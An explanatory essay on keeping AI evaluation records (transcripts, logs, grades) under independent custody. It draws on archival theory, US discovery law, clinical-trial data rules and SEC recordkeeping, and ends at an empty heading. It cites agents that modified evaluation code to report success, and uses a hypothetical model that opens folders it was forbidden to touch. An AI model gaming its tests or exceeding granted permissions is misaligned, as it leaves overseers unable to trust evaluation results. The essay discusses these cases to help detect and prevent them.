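# Independent custody of AI evaluation records

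## The records an AI evaluation leaves and who handles them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under conditions that a tester sets. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, evaluate their own models and sometimes let outside organisations do so too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation more broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations operating them. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who can then assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Almost none of the users, insurers, investors and policymakers who act on the results watched the tests.

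These people can check only the evaluation record, if they can check anything. The record is whatever the evaluation produced that a later reader could use to test its conclusion, such as transcripts, scores, settings, logs and drafts. Whoever stores it can usually also lose it, alter it or refuse to show it. Custody is independent, roughly, when the company being assessed cannot do any of those things unnoticed and the keeper has nothing to gain from what the record contains.

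### How an evaluation runs

Before an outside evaluation can begin, the developer has to give the evaluator access to a model that the public may not yet be able to use. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically do this through custom contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. The first records therefore predate any test and include the contract, the test plan and the exact version of the model on offer.

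The evaluator then runs the tests with a harness, a program that sends tasks to the model, carries out the model's requests to use tools, and tracks the results. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that act over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide an agent's run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task, its constraints, the available tools and any standing instructions to the model. Execution is a loop in which the model writes a reply, often including some of its reasoning, the reply triggers a tool call, and the call's result feeds into the next reply. A run may involve a few tool calls or thousands of steps. The outputs are the model's final submission and the verdict of a grader, which may be a simple matching rule,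 a set of software tests, or another language model following a written marking guide.

Each of these stages leaves its own record. The transcript records what went into the model and what came out. A log can also hold tool outputs, terminal commands, error codes, timestamps and counts of the text processed, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, marking guide and decision as well, because a grader can turn clear-cut behaviour into a misleading score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has a *Best Practice* guide for third-party evaluators. In it, the Network asks for full logs of both the tested model and any model that graded it, as well as the model version,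 the company that served it, the version of the test code and all relevant settings. It also wants labels that separate debugging runs from final ones, and a list of the settings that the evaluator tried and dropped. Without that list, a reader cannot tell whether the published figure came from the only configuration tried or the best of many.

At the end, the evaluator writes a report. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's federal industry department, ISED, says the report should include the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest.

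Keeping only the score would be much cheaper, but as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. Only the transcript shows the difference. Transcripts can also reveal flaws in a test that lower a model's score. The same researchers read logs from an airline customer-service benchmark and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. After they removed those tasks, the average rate at which 13 agents solved a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Developers therefore have their own reasons to want good records, even if they may also have reasons to want them gone.

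### Five roles

Every arrangement for handling these records involves five roles. The *evaluated party* is the developer whose model or practices are being assessed and, in some evaluations, the AI system itself. The *evaluator* runs the test or audit and draws the conclusion. The *writer* records events as they happen, and in AI testing is usually the harness software. The *custodian* stores the record and decides whether to keep, change, delete or release it. The *relying party*, such as a regulator, court, customer or member of the public, was not present but has to act on the record.

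A single organisation can fill several of these roles. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier developers, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives its members' account of normal practice. Internal teams typically assess a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Outside assessors may then confirm that work, test the same claims by different methods, or contribute expertise the developer lacks. When a developer's own staff run the test on its own machines and store the logs there, the developer is the evaluated party, the evaluator and the custodian, its software is the writer, and only the relying party is outside the company.

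An outside evaluator may not be the one who keeps the records. If it runs the harness on its own computers and stores the files there, it is both evaluator and custodian. Brundage and colleagues suggest other access arrangements, including one in which an auditor reads sensitive documents at the developer's offices under a nondisclosure agreement. That auditor may reach an entirely independent conclusion, but the developer is still the custodian because the documents never leave its offices.

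An evaluator can add another custodian almost by accident. The research organisation Transluce offers a tool called Docent for searching transcripts, and its *Inspect* guide describes how to convert and upload a whole directory of evaluation logs. An evaluator who does this creates a second set of copies, held by a second custodian. The tested model can also gain unintended control over what is recorded. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents modified evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of what they had done.

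### An invented example

Suppose an outside evaluator runs 400 tests on a model that its developer has not yet released. Dubois and colleagues describe an evaluation of the same size, in which agents attempted 40 hacking challenges ten times each. In 394 of the hypothetical transcripts, the model stays within the permissions the evaluator gave it. In the other six, it acts outside them, for instance by opening files that its instructions had put off limits. The developer hopes to release the model soon and would prefer that those six transcripts did not exist.

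It may be acting in good faith. Its engineers may believe that the instructions were ambiguous and that the six cases resulted more from the test than from the model, and the airline benchmark shows that such complaints are sometimes right. Settling the matter requires the six transcripts, the instructions the model received, and enough of the other 394 transcripts for comparison.

### Five ways a record can go wrong

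*Omission* is a failure to write the record. The harness might not capture the command the model used to open the forbidden file. This can happen by accident. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists a bug fix for Inspect, its open-source harness, that stops agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording. Inspect also omits some records by default to save space. According to UK AISI's *Log Files* documentation, it keeps the raw exchange with the model's servers only for the first few calls and for calls that end in an error. The ordinary transcript still exists, but there will probably be no raw exchange to compare it with at step 900.

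*Rewriting* changes an existing record. Someone could cut the incriminating command from each of the six transcripts, or change only the grader's note beside them. Plenty of rewriting is honest, since evaluators have to correct scores that were wrong because of bugs in the grader.

*Fabrication* means creating a record of something that did not happen. For example, someone might invent six transcripts in which the model behaves well and file them under the numbers of the real ones. A fabricated file can have perfect integrity, meaning that nobody has changed it since it was written, and still be false.

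*Deletion* removes a record after it has been written. If the six files are deleted, 394 remain, and a reader who does not know that there were 400 tests has no reason to look for the others. Like omission, deletion damages completeness, which requires that everything that belongs in the record was entered and is still there. Deletion can be hard to distinguish from routine data cleaning. Dubois and colleagues sensibly filtered out empty and incomplete runs before analysing their logs, and left the original archive intact. But suppose the evaluator had stopped one of the six runs halfway after seeing what the model was doing. A filter for incomplete runs would drop that transcript from the analysis without anyone having decided to hide it.

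*Withholding* leaves the record intact but keeps it from the people who need it. The evaluator might hold all 400 transcripts under a contract that lets it publish only an average score. Withholding is the hardest of the five to condemn in general, because some of it is necessary. ISED lists three kinds of material that evaluators should consider withholding: datasets with safety-critical content, findings about how to defeat a model's safeguards, and test questions that would lose their value if they leaked into the training data of later models. It proposes giving governments and other trusted bodies more detail than the general public. Kirgis and colleagues similarly recommend redaction and controlled access for independent evaluators. Both proposals require someone to decide who gets access, and that decision belongs to the custodian.

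### One transcript, from the model to the report

One of the six, here called transcript 217, records a model that was asked to repair a faulty program and had permission to touch only one folder. The model repaired the program, but while doing so it opened a second folder that it had been instructed not to open. In this version of the example, the evaluator runs the harness on its own computers, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the contract lets the developer comment on the draft report.

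| Step | What happens to transcript 217 | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The developer's servers generate each of the model's replies and send it to the harness | The developer, which controls the model version and settings behind the replies |
| Recording | The harness writes the exchange into a log file | The evaluator's staff; the model too, if it can reach the harness or the log |
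| Grading | The grader sees a repaired program and adds a pass | Whoever runs or re-runs the grader |
| Review | An analyst notices the second folder, tags the transcript and uploads a copy to an outside platform | The evaluator's staff; the platform's operator, for the copy |
| Drafting | The evaluator describes the incident and cites transcript 217 by number | The evaluator, for the file and the text; the developer, for the text only, through comments or contractual rights |
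| Citation | The published report devotes one sentence to the incident | The custodian, who still holds the file and decides who may open it |

The developer never has access to the stored file in this sequence, but it can still influence the evaluation. Before the harness writes anything, the developer determines which model answers, and the International Network warns that different providers may serve the same nominal model with materially different capabilities. After the analysis, the developer can press for a sentence to be softened or removed. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. The history of transcript 217 suggests that the two may be hard to separate, since "the instructions were ambiguous" is both a factual correction and a defence.

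In between, the evaluator has nearly all the control over the records, and the common tools make it easy to change them. Inspect by default writes its log to an ordinary folder on the machine that runs the test. A single log file holds many attempts, so transcript 217 would be one entry among others. The software has a function for correcting scores that preserves the old value and records who made the change and why. But UK AISI also documents a simpler method, in which the holder reads the log into memory, edits it and writes it back to the same place. The holder can also regrade the attempts at any later date. Under the default options in UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, new scores go into a separate file beside the old ones, but other options replace the old scores or the old file. These features suit a research tool whose users mostly want to fix their own mistakes, but they also mean that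 anyone who relies on the sentence about transcript 217 is trusting everyone who has had write access to that folder.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

Three technical devices reduce the amount of trust needed. The first is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file with a public procedure. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and if the procedure is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches the first. Evaluators already use hashes to identify the exact version of their test code, which the International Network tells them to record as the "code commit hash". If the report on the 400 tests printed the hash of transcript 217, a regulator who obtained the file two years later could recompute the hash and check whether it matched the printed one.

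A *digital signature* is a value that a signer computes from a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. If the evaluator signed transcript 217, the developer could not pass off a doctored version as the evaluator's own, but the evaluator could still sign a doctored version itself.

An *append-only log* is a list that accepts new entries at the end and allows no change to earlier ones. If the harness had entered all 400 transcripts in such a list as it wrote them, nobody could later remove the six without leaving a gap. But somebody or something has to enforce the rule. Inspect keeps what its documentation calls an append-only history of edits to a log's tags and metadata, with an author and a reason for each edit. Inspect stores that history inside the log file, which whoever holds the file can rewrite.

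## When custody counts as independent

Hashes, signatures and append-only logs still leave somebody holding the file, so a reader has to judge the holder as well as the technology. Custody of an evaluation record is independent when it meets three conditions:

- *Interference:* the evaluated party cannot alter, delete or withhold the record unnoticed.
- *Direction:* the evaluated party does not direct the custodian.
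- *Stake:* the custodian has nothing to gain or lose from what the record contains.

This definition combines ideas from three older fields. Archivists worked out what it means for a keeper of records to have no stake in them. US courts have a test for who controls a document, and clinical trial regulators forbid a trial's sponsor from having sole control of the data.

### Possession, ownership, access and the evaluator's independence

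Possession means having the files, and ownership means having legal title to them. A cloud company possesses many files that it never looks at, while its customers decide which ones to keep. A developer could own its transcripts while an archive held them, and custody could still be independent if ownership gave the developer no right to take the files back or have them destroyed. Archivists often use "custody" for both possession and ownership, and a definition cited by the Society of American Archivists covers both legal and physical ownership. Separating the two is more useful for AI evaluations because a contract can give one party the title and another the files.

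Access is permission to look. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration describes several degrees of access in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from a system's inputs and outputs alone to the components of the model itself. One commenter suggested to the agency that AI oversight could copy the New York Federal Reserve, which embeds a team in every major bank in New York. Such a team might read almost everything inside an AI company but keep none of it, like the auditor who reads documents at the developer's offices.

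The evaluator's independence is a separate matter, which concerns who controls the person drawing the conclusion. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades it from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate organisation paid by the audited company gets 2. An auditor gets 3 if someone other than the audited company appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. The paper grades evidence on its own scale, according to who could have tampered with it undetected. An AI agent's own account of its actions gets 0. Logs get 1 if the agent cannot alter them but its provider can. Evidence gets 2 if any change after logging would be detectable, and 3 if, in addition, nobody could have fabricated it before logging.

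The remaining scale measures how far the auditor's AI tools share components with the audited system, such as the same underlying model. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, g = min(P, S, E), where P is control of the auditor, S is separateness of components and E is evidence. If an auditor scores the maximum of 3 for P and S but works from logs that the developer could have edited, the grade is min(3, 3, 1) = 1. A very good auditor does not make up for poor logs, even partly, because honesty does not help an auditor read a file that somebody removed before the audit began.

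### How each condition can fail alone

Suppose a university library stores the 400 transcripts from the earlier example, including the six in which the model exceeded its permissions. The library takes no instructions from the developer and has no stake in how the model behaved. But the developer's engineers helped set up the storage and kept an administrator account that can edit both the files and the log of who opened them. This arrangement fails only the interference condition, but that is enough to make the custody not independent. Even if the engineers never use the account, a regulator who reads the files two years later has no way to confirm that.

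Suppose a storage company holds the transcripts instead. It publishes a list of every file and every change, so no file can be removed unnoticed, and it charges a flat fee, so it earns the same whatever the transcripts contain. But its contract allows the developer to order deletions. The developer orders the six transcripts deleted, and the public list shows this. The arrangement fails only on direction, because the developer can tell the company what to do with the records. The public can still judge the developer for the deletion, but nobody can now test its defence that the instructions were ambiguous.

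A custodian can fail the stake condition by having an interest that conflicts with the developer's. An insurer that covers the developer's liability could store the transcripts securely and refuse all instructions, yet save money if the transcripts showed that the developer had ignored a known problem. More commonly, an evaluator keeps its own records. If it has published a finding about six transcripts, it has some reason to hope that the full archive does not reveal badly written instructions or a faulty grader. This stake may be small, and the evaluator may still be the best custodian available.

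### Archivists on custody

Hilary Jenkinson, who spent forty-eight years at Britain's Public Record Office and ran it for the last seven, based the value of records as evidence on an unbroken chain of custody. The Society of American Archivists' *chain of custody* entry defines this as the succession of offices or persons who have held the materials since their creation. Because a court might one day need any record, Jenkinson considered protecting records from later outside contamination the archivist's most important task. According to Eastwood (2004), in *Jenkinson's Writings on Some Enduring Archival Themes*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commissioned his *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922) out of concern for the records of the First World War.

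Jenkinson wanted records to stay with the body that created them and then with its legitimate successors, so his chain of custody was unbroken but not independent. As the Society of American Archivists summarises his argument, the creating body has its own interest in protecting its records from tampering. A tax office that falsified its own ledgers would soon be unable to collect taxes. The same reasoning applies to test logs that an AI developer's own engineers use, but it is much weaker for a transcript whose main readers will be outsiders deciding whether to trust the developer.

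T. R. Schellenberg, an archivist at the National Archives of the United States, rejected Jenkinson's rule of continuous custody as unworkable there. He still considered custody essential to protecting the integrity of records after the archives received them. For AI evaluations, his position implies that a custodian can vouch for a file from the day it arrived but has to rely on others for its earlier history.

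Luciana Duranti went further and required the keeper to be neutral. She is an archival scholar who worked on InterPARES, an international project on preserving electronic records that began in 1998. In *Continuity and Transformation in the Role of the Archivist* (2006), she wrote that a "trusted custodian" must act as a neutral third party, with no stake in the content of the records and no reason to alter them. It must also prevent anyone else from altering them, by accident or on purpose. It needs suitable training and a preservation system that can acquire and keep accurate copies. InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria* requires the custodian to demonstrate that it has no reason to alter the records or let others do so.

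Duranti's historical precedent is the quaestores of the Roman republic, officials who looked after records written on wax. Clerks brought the tablets to the archive through an underground tunnel as soon as an office had finished with them, so nobody could erase or change them on the way. Digital files are about as easy to alter as wax. Duranti adds that because no digital original survives, future users will have only the preserver's word that they can trust what they read.

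She allows the trusted custodian to be a professional in charge of an in-house unit. Such an archivist may have no stake in the records, but their employer can still give them orders. Archival theory therefore supplies the stake condition and much of the interference condition, but the direction condition has to come from elsewhere.

A custodian can do little about a record that was inaccurate or incomplete when it was created. Duranti distinguishes a record's authenticity, meaning that it is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it, from its reliability as a statement of fact. The creator and preserver share responsibility for authenticity, but reliability depends on the creator alone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an operator of verification software that took readings from 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because the readings might have been partial. In 74 of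 those cases, the reading had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. Even if a neutral custodian preserved such a reading perfectly, it would contain only the first part of the page.

### Control in US civil procedure

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one side in a US federal lawsuit require the other to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Any one of the three is enough, so a company cannot avoid producing files simply by storing them with somebody else.

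Courts disagree about what control means. Some require a legal right to obtain the documents on demand, while others also accept a practical ability to get them. The federal appeals court for the western states took the narrower view in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999). It upheld a lower court's refusal to make a US accounting firm produce papers held by a Swiss firm in the same international network, because the US firm had no legal right to obtain them.

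Lawyers use this test to determine who can be made to hand over documents. The direction condition applies it to whether an archive is independent. If a developer's contract entitles it to recall the transcripts from an archive, a court would probably treat them as within the developer's control, and a regulator should likewise hesitate to treat the archive as independent. The practical-ability version of the test is more useful here, because a developer that is an archive's only large customer may be able to direct the archive without a contractual right to do so.

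The legal test for control is too broad for judging independence. A developer with a right to demand a copy of transcript 217 has control of that copy for the purposes of a lawsuit, but it has no power over the file that stays in the archive. Custody isn't independent if the developer can decide what happens to the custodian's own copy, including who else may read it.

### The clinical-trial rule

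Drug regulators have had to write practical instructions to address similar concerns. A clinical trial has a sponsor, usually the company that wants to sell the drug, and investigators, the doctors who run the trial at hospitals and clinics. The sponsor commonly provides the software that investigators use to enter patients' results. Without some safeguard, the sponsor, which has the most to gain from a good result, would have sole control of the only complete set of data.

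The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) denies the sponsor exclusive control of the data "at any point in time". It must be possible to check everything the sponsor holds against a copy that the sponsor does not hold. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) includes the same prohibition in E6(R3), its guideline on good clinical practice, "to prevent undetectable changes". According to CT Toolkit's *Summary of Key Changes in the ICH E6 (R3) Guidelines*, the section with this rule is new in the latest revision. The revision took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, according to The Front Room's *ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice*.

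The investigator enters a result, and the system stores it on a server. The European Medicines Agency does not accept a server under the sponsor's sole control, or one run by a provider that is not independent of the sponsor. Even with an independent provider, the investigator should be able to download a certified copy at the time. A copy is certified when a person or a tested automatic process has checked that it contains the same information as the original, including the data that describe its context and structure. The system also keeps an audit trail, a secure, time-stamped record of each creation, change and deletion. Under the ICH guideline, the sponsor may change an investigator's entry only if the change is justified and documented and the investigator agreed to it beforehand.

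Before an investigator loses access to the database at the end of a trial, they must receive a full copy with its audit trail and have enough time to review it. The copy should be usable without advanced technical skills. If a service provider hosts the data, the copy should not pass through the sponsor, because the sponsor would then have exclusive control during the transfer. An AI evaluator working on a developer's platform similarly loses access when its contract ends. Under an equivalent rule, the developer could not close the evaluator's account until the evaluator had received its own copy of the transcripts and checked them.

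The rule is somewhat flexible. A sponsor may use other technical measures that prevent sole control, such as an independent tamper-proof ledger that anyone can use to verify the data, if it justifies and documents the choice. If the sponsor is a hospital, its central IT department may host the data as long as that department has no other part in running the trial. Under the guideline, the hospital should justify this degree of independence and write it into its agreements in advance. The investigator may also have to go without certain data during the trial if seeing them would reveal which patients were receiving the drug.

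The European rule does not require investigators to be neutral. They may badly want a trial to succeed, and they enter much of the data themselves. The rule meets the interference condition by ensuring that there is always a copy outside the sponsor's reach to check the sponsor's version against. It partly meets the direction condition by requiring hosting contracts to protect the investigator's control. It does almost nothing to meet the stake condition, which suggests that regulators thought a second copy held by an interested party was worth having even where no disinterested keeper was available.

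### Hard cases

*The developer holds the only decryption key.* An archive stores all 400 transcripts in encrypted form, and the developer cannot touch the stored files. But nobody can read transcript 217 unless the developer agrees, and destroying the key would have the same effect as destroying the file. If the developer lost the key, the loss might go unnoticed until someone asked to see the transcript. According to InterPARES, a custodian cannot preserve an electronic record as a stored object, only the ability to reproduce it with its content and required form intact. An archive without the key lacks that ability and cannot even check that the encrypted file contains a transcript. Custody is therefore not independent, though it might be if several parties each held part of the key.

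*The evaluator has a copy and the developer has the original.* InterPARES treats a faithful copy of an electronic record as equivalent to the original in its consequences, so how the evaluator got its copy matters much more than which file came first. If the harness sent each transcript to the evaluator as it was written, the evaluator can expose any later change to the developer's version. If the developer supplied the copy a month afterwards, the evaluator can prove only what it received that day, and the copy would not show whether the developer had already removed the six. The European Medicines Agency addresses this problem by preferring a copy that the sponsor has never held. An evaluator's direct copy passes the interference condition, and direction then depends on whether the contract lets the developer demand that the copy be destroyed.

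*Two parties hold identical copies.* Matching copies are good evidence that neither party has changed its own, if no single person can change both. Under the European guideline, backups should be in separate physical locations and on separate networks, and not behind the same firewall as the original data. Two folders under one administrator password count as one copy for this purpose. If the developer and the evaluator hold the copies and the copies later differ, a reader can tell that someone altered a file, but not who, unless an outsider holds a hash from before the dispute. The two could also agree to delete the six transcripts. Joint custody is independent if at least one holder meets all three conditions for its own copy and relying parties know where to find that copy.

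A similar weakness can arise when a neutral archive rents its storage. In their terminology for the later InterPARES Trust project, Pearce-Moses, Duranti and Rogers warn that public trust in archives developed around tangible records in an archive's own custody, and that archives should re-examine this basis for trust when they hand custody to a cloud provider. If the cloud provider is also the developer under evaluation, the archive's separate copy may be stored on the developer's machines.

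*The custodian may keep the record but may not show it to anyone.* Whether this custody is independent depends on who imposed the ban and whether it has exceptions. For Duranti, preserving records includes ensuring continuous access to them, so a keeper who can never open the archive fulfills only part of that role. If the developer wrote the ban into the contract, the developer has decided about release, and the direction condition fails. If a security law restricts the transcripts to a regulator and the courts, custody can be independent even though the public cannot see them. The custodian can still confirm how many transcripts it holds and produce them when the regulator or a court asks. If the ban has no exceptions, the transcripts may survive intact for decades without anyone being able to check the report against them.

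## What counts as an overlap between the evaluated party and the custodian

An overlap is any tie that gives the evaluated party power over the custodian or the record. Shares, fees and careers can lead the people who keep the record to do what the developer wants without being told to. Passwords, contract clauses and control of a building can give the developer more direct power over the files. Almost every custodian will have some tie to the developer, because the developer supplies part of the material and somebody has to pay for storing it. The important questions are what each tie would let the developer do to a file, whether an outsider could find out about the tie, and how to remove it.

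### Common ownership

If a developer owns the company that stores its transcripts, it can appoint the directors, set the budget and dismiss anyone who refuses to delete a file. A parent company that owns both has the same power. It also profits when the developer does well, so its archive has a stake in the results. A small shareholding gives the developer few votes, but if the archive's founders hope the developer will buy the rest of the company, they may act in its interest without being told to.

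Outsiders can often find controlling shareholders in company registers and annual accounts. Minority stakes in private companies are harder to find, and the custodian would probably have to declare them. Selling the shares removes the tie. Handing the voting rights to an outside trustee removes most of the shareholder's power but leaves the financial interest.

ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for inspection bodies, which check whether things such as products, plants and processes meet requirements. Its 2012 edition sorted these bodies into three classes. A Type A body is an independent third party. A Type B body is a separate unit of a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation. A Type C body, like Type B, is involved with the kind of item it inspects, but it may work for outside customers. A Type A body may not share owners with a company that designs, makes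 or uses the inspected items, unless those owners cannot influence the result. The 2012 edition treats shared board appointees, shared senior managers and contractual commitments in much the same way.

The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 has only two classes, Type A and Type non-A, a change that ISO (2026) describes as reducing ambiguity. UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* gives inspection bodies three years from March 2026 to switch from the old classes. In both editions, the class describes the inspection body. A Type A body could still keep its files on a client's server, so a similar scheme for AI evaluations would have to classify the custodian separately.

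### Payment and other business

A developer that pays for storage can decline to renew the contract. This matters more when the developer provides a larger share of the custodian's income, including income from unrelated work. A consultancy might keep evaluation records for a small fee while earning far more from the same developer for other services. Company accounts rarely break income down by customer, although joint press releases sometimes reveal the other work.

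Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, propose a way to grade this kind of dependence. They treat an evaluator as controlling its infrastructure if it controls the resources for the whole funded period and the provider cannot withdraw them at will. A philanthropic grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, while free computing credits from a provider give only partial control. In the twelve African evaluation projects they graded, evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on other people's infrastructure were at most partly independent.

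The sample is small and mostly concerns running tests, but the distinction applies to storage too. A developer that pays for ten years of storage in advance, with no right to a refund, gives up most of the leverage over the custodian that it would have if it paid monthly. Payment by a regulator, or from a levy on all developers, would remove the financial tie altogether.

Records can also be lost when the evaluated party stops paying the custodian. FINRA, which examines most US securities brokers, raised concerns about storage contracts that let the provider delete a broker's records, typically when the broker stopped paying. In a 2022 Federal Register release, the US Securities and Exchange Commission declared such clauses inconsistent with its rules. If a provider deletes records this way, the broker has broken the rule and the provider may also be liable. Without a similar rule, an AI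 developer could get rid of inconvenient transcripts by leaving a storage bill unpaid, and the loss would look like an administrative error.

### Staff who move or report across

A manager at the developer can give orders to any archive employee who reports to them. Job moves between the two organisations have subtler effects. An archivist who used to work for the developer may still have friends or a working login there, and one who hopes to work there next year has a reason to accommodate the developer. Outsiders can find reporting lines in organisation charts and past jobs in public career histories, but they will usually learn about a hoped-for job only once the archivist has taken it.

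The remedies are a separate reporting line, cancellation of old accounts on the day someone leaves, and a waiting period before custodians may join a developer they have dealt with. Waiting periods could make staffing difficult. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the specialists needed to audit frontier models as scarce.

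The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses a narrower version of the problem in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. Under control AC-5, separation of duties, an organisation must identify the duties that different people should perform and set access rights accordingly. For example, the staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions, because someone who did both could grant themselves access and erase the evidence. NIST presents the control as a way to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Two people can satisfy AC-5 even if they report to the same manager, who can give orders to both.

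### Administrator rights, cloud accounts and encryption keys

An administrator can usually change or delete files without asking anyone. The holder of a cloud account can also close the account with everything in it, and whoever holds the only decryption key can make the files unreadable. These powers are almost invisible from outside, so an auditor would have to ask the custodian for a list of accounts and permissions and a log of administrators' commands.

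Such a log is less useful if the administrators can edit it. NIST's control AU-9, protection of audit information, requires an organisation to protect both its audit records and its logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. It also requires an alert when someone detects such an attempt. The catalogue then lists stronger versions. An organisation can:

- write the audit trail to media that physically cannot be rewritten
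- store the records on a physically different system from the one under audit, or one with a different operating system
- let only some privileged users manage the logging
- require two people to approve moving or deleting records
- give some privileged users permission to read the records but not to change them

NIST explains the restriction on privileged users by noting that those who are the subject of an audit may make its records unreliable, by inhibiting the audit or modifying the records. This reasoning fits an AI developer well.

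Even so, AU-9 does not require an outside custodian. Its base text forbids only unauthorised changes, and the organisation decides whom to authorise. Tarleton State University's *AU-9* policy, for instance, makes the university's own resource custodians responsible for protecting the logs. That is reasonable for a university defending its records against hackers and rogue employees, but an AI developer could comply the same way and keep full control of every transcript.

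Removing this overlap means moving the files to an account that the custodian pays for and administers, with keys the custodian controls. The developer can keep permission to read the files. Somebody also has to check periodically that nobody has restored old permissions.

### Contract terms on redaction, return or destruction

A developer can have good reasons for these terms, such as protecting trade secrets, but a right to redact also lets it decide what readers see. A right to have materials returned can leave the evaluator without evidence to support its report, and if the developer has them destroyed instead, that evidence may no longer exist.

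Redaction does the least harm if it produces a separate copy. NIST control AU-7 requires tools that summarise audit records to leave the original content and its time order unchanged. A custodian could apply the same rule to redaction by releasing an edited copy of transcript 217 and keeping the original sealed. If the developer and the evaluator disagreed about a redaction, a third party could then check the original.

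Outsiders cannot tell whether a contract has a destruction clause unless they are allowed to read it. Custodians could publish their standard terms, or state that no client has the right to demand deletion during the retention period. Sealing records in an archive can often replace destroying them, although this will not satisfy a developer who mainly fears theft.

US securities law uses another remedy, which is to have the custodian make a promise to someone other than its client. An outside company that keeps a broker's records must file a written undertaking with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), the company agrees to let officials examine the records and to promptly supply "true, correct, complete, and current" copies. The records still belong to the broker. An AI evaluator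 could give a regulator a similar undertaking before signing a developer's contract, so that the evaluator and developer could not later agree to a clause that contradicted it.

### Premises and devices

A developer that controls the building can refuse entry, see who comes in and stop anything from leaving. If it controls a laptop, it may be able to read or erase the files remotely. Notes kept on a company laptop are not independently held, however careful and independent the evaluator is.

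An outsider can ask where the evaluation took place, who owned the equipment and whether the developer's software managed it. The evaluator can inspect its own device for such software, though it may have to rely on the developer's word about the network. It can avoid most of the problem by using its own equipment and sending copies of the records off site during the work. If the material is too sensitive to leave the site, the evaluator can at least have a locked machine that the developer's staff cannot administer, but it still depends on the developer for physical access to that machine.

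The Commission faced a similar difficulty when deciding what storage companies had to promise. It explained in the Federal Register that anyone who wants paper or microfilm records needs the storage company to let them in or make a copy. But a broker can often reach its electronic records remotely, without help. The Commission therefore let cloud providers give a lighter undertaking, in which they promise to help officials get access and not to impede it, and kept the traditional undertaking for paper and microfilm.

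### The evaluated AI system and its own record

If an AI system can write to the log of its own test, the evaluated party holds one of the custodian's powers, even if nobody at the developer knows it. The system might damage the log by accident, for instance while tidying up files, and the result for a later reader could be much the same as deliberate tampering. A list of the permissions the system had during the test will reveal the overlap. Keeping the log where the system has no write permission removes it. This is another reason to follow NIST's advice to keep audit records on a separate system, where a compromise of the audited system does not automatically compromise them.

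A harder case arises when the evaluator uses the evaluated model to sort or summarise the transcripts. Even without access to the originals, the model may influence which ones a person reads. Suppose the model misinterpreted an instruction in six of 400 transcripts, and an analyst reads only those the model marks as unusual. The model may misinterpret the instruction again during the review and mark the six as ordinary. The report would then be wrong even though the archive was intact. A second analyst could use the originals to find the error, either by reading a random sample of the transcripts marked as ordinary or by having an unrelated model sort the whole set again and comparing the results. The report should therefore name the model that did the sorting.

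### A rule that accepts overlap

US broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves, keep the records that regulators use to check their conduct. This overlap is about as complete as possible. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 allows it but limits what a firm can do with the records and gives regulators a way to access them.

Until the Commission amended the rule in 2022, firms had to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. They may now instead use an audit trail that identifies, where applicable, who made each change and holds enough information to re-create the original record. A firm that chose this option for transcript 217 could correct the grader's score, but an examiner could still recover the old one.

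The old rule also required firms to give an outside party access to their electronic records. That party promised to help regulators download the records if the firm failed to. The Commission at first proposed to replace the outsider with a senior officer of the firm. Companies had complained that the requirement was outdated and that giving outsiders access to client information exposed them to leaks and cyberattacks. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, objected that the outsider gave regulators independent access to the records, which gave firms a reason to cooperate from the start.

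The final rule lets each firm choose between an unaffiliated third party and a designated executive. The executive must be able to provide the records, either personally or through a specialist who reports to them. They may appoint up to two deputies and three specialists but remain responsible for providing the records. The Commission originally wanted the executive to have "independent access", meaning access without relying on anyone else at the firm. This independence is much narrower than an outside custodian's, because the executive is still an employee of the firm.

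The compromise seems defensible for brokers, because they have a legal duty to keep the records and examiners can demand them. A developer that voluntarily agrees to an evaluation might have neither safeguard. If it copied only the provision for a designated executive, it would be promising that one of its own managers could open the archive, but no outsider would be entitled to ask for access.

### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

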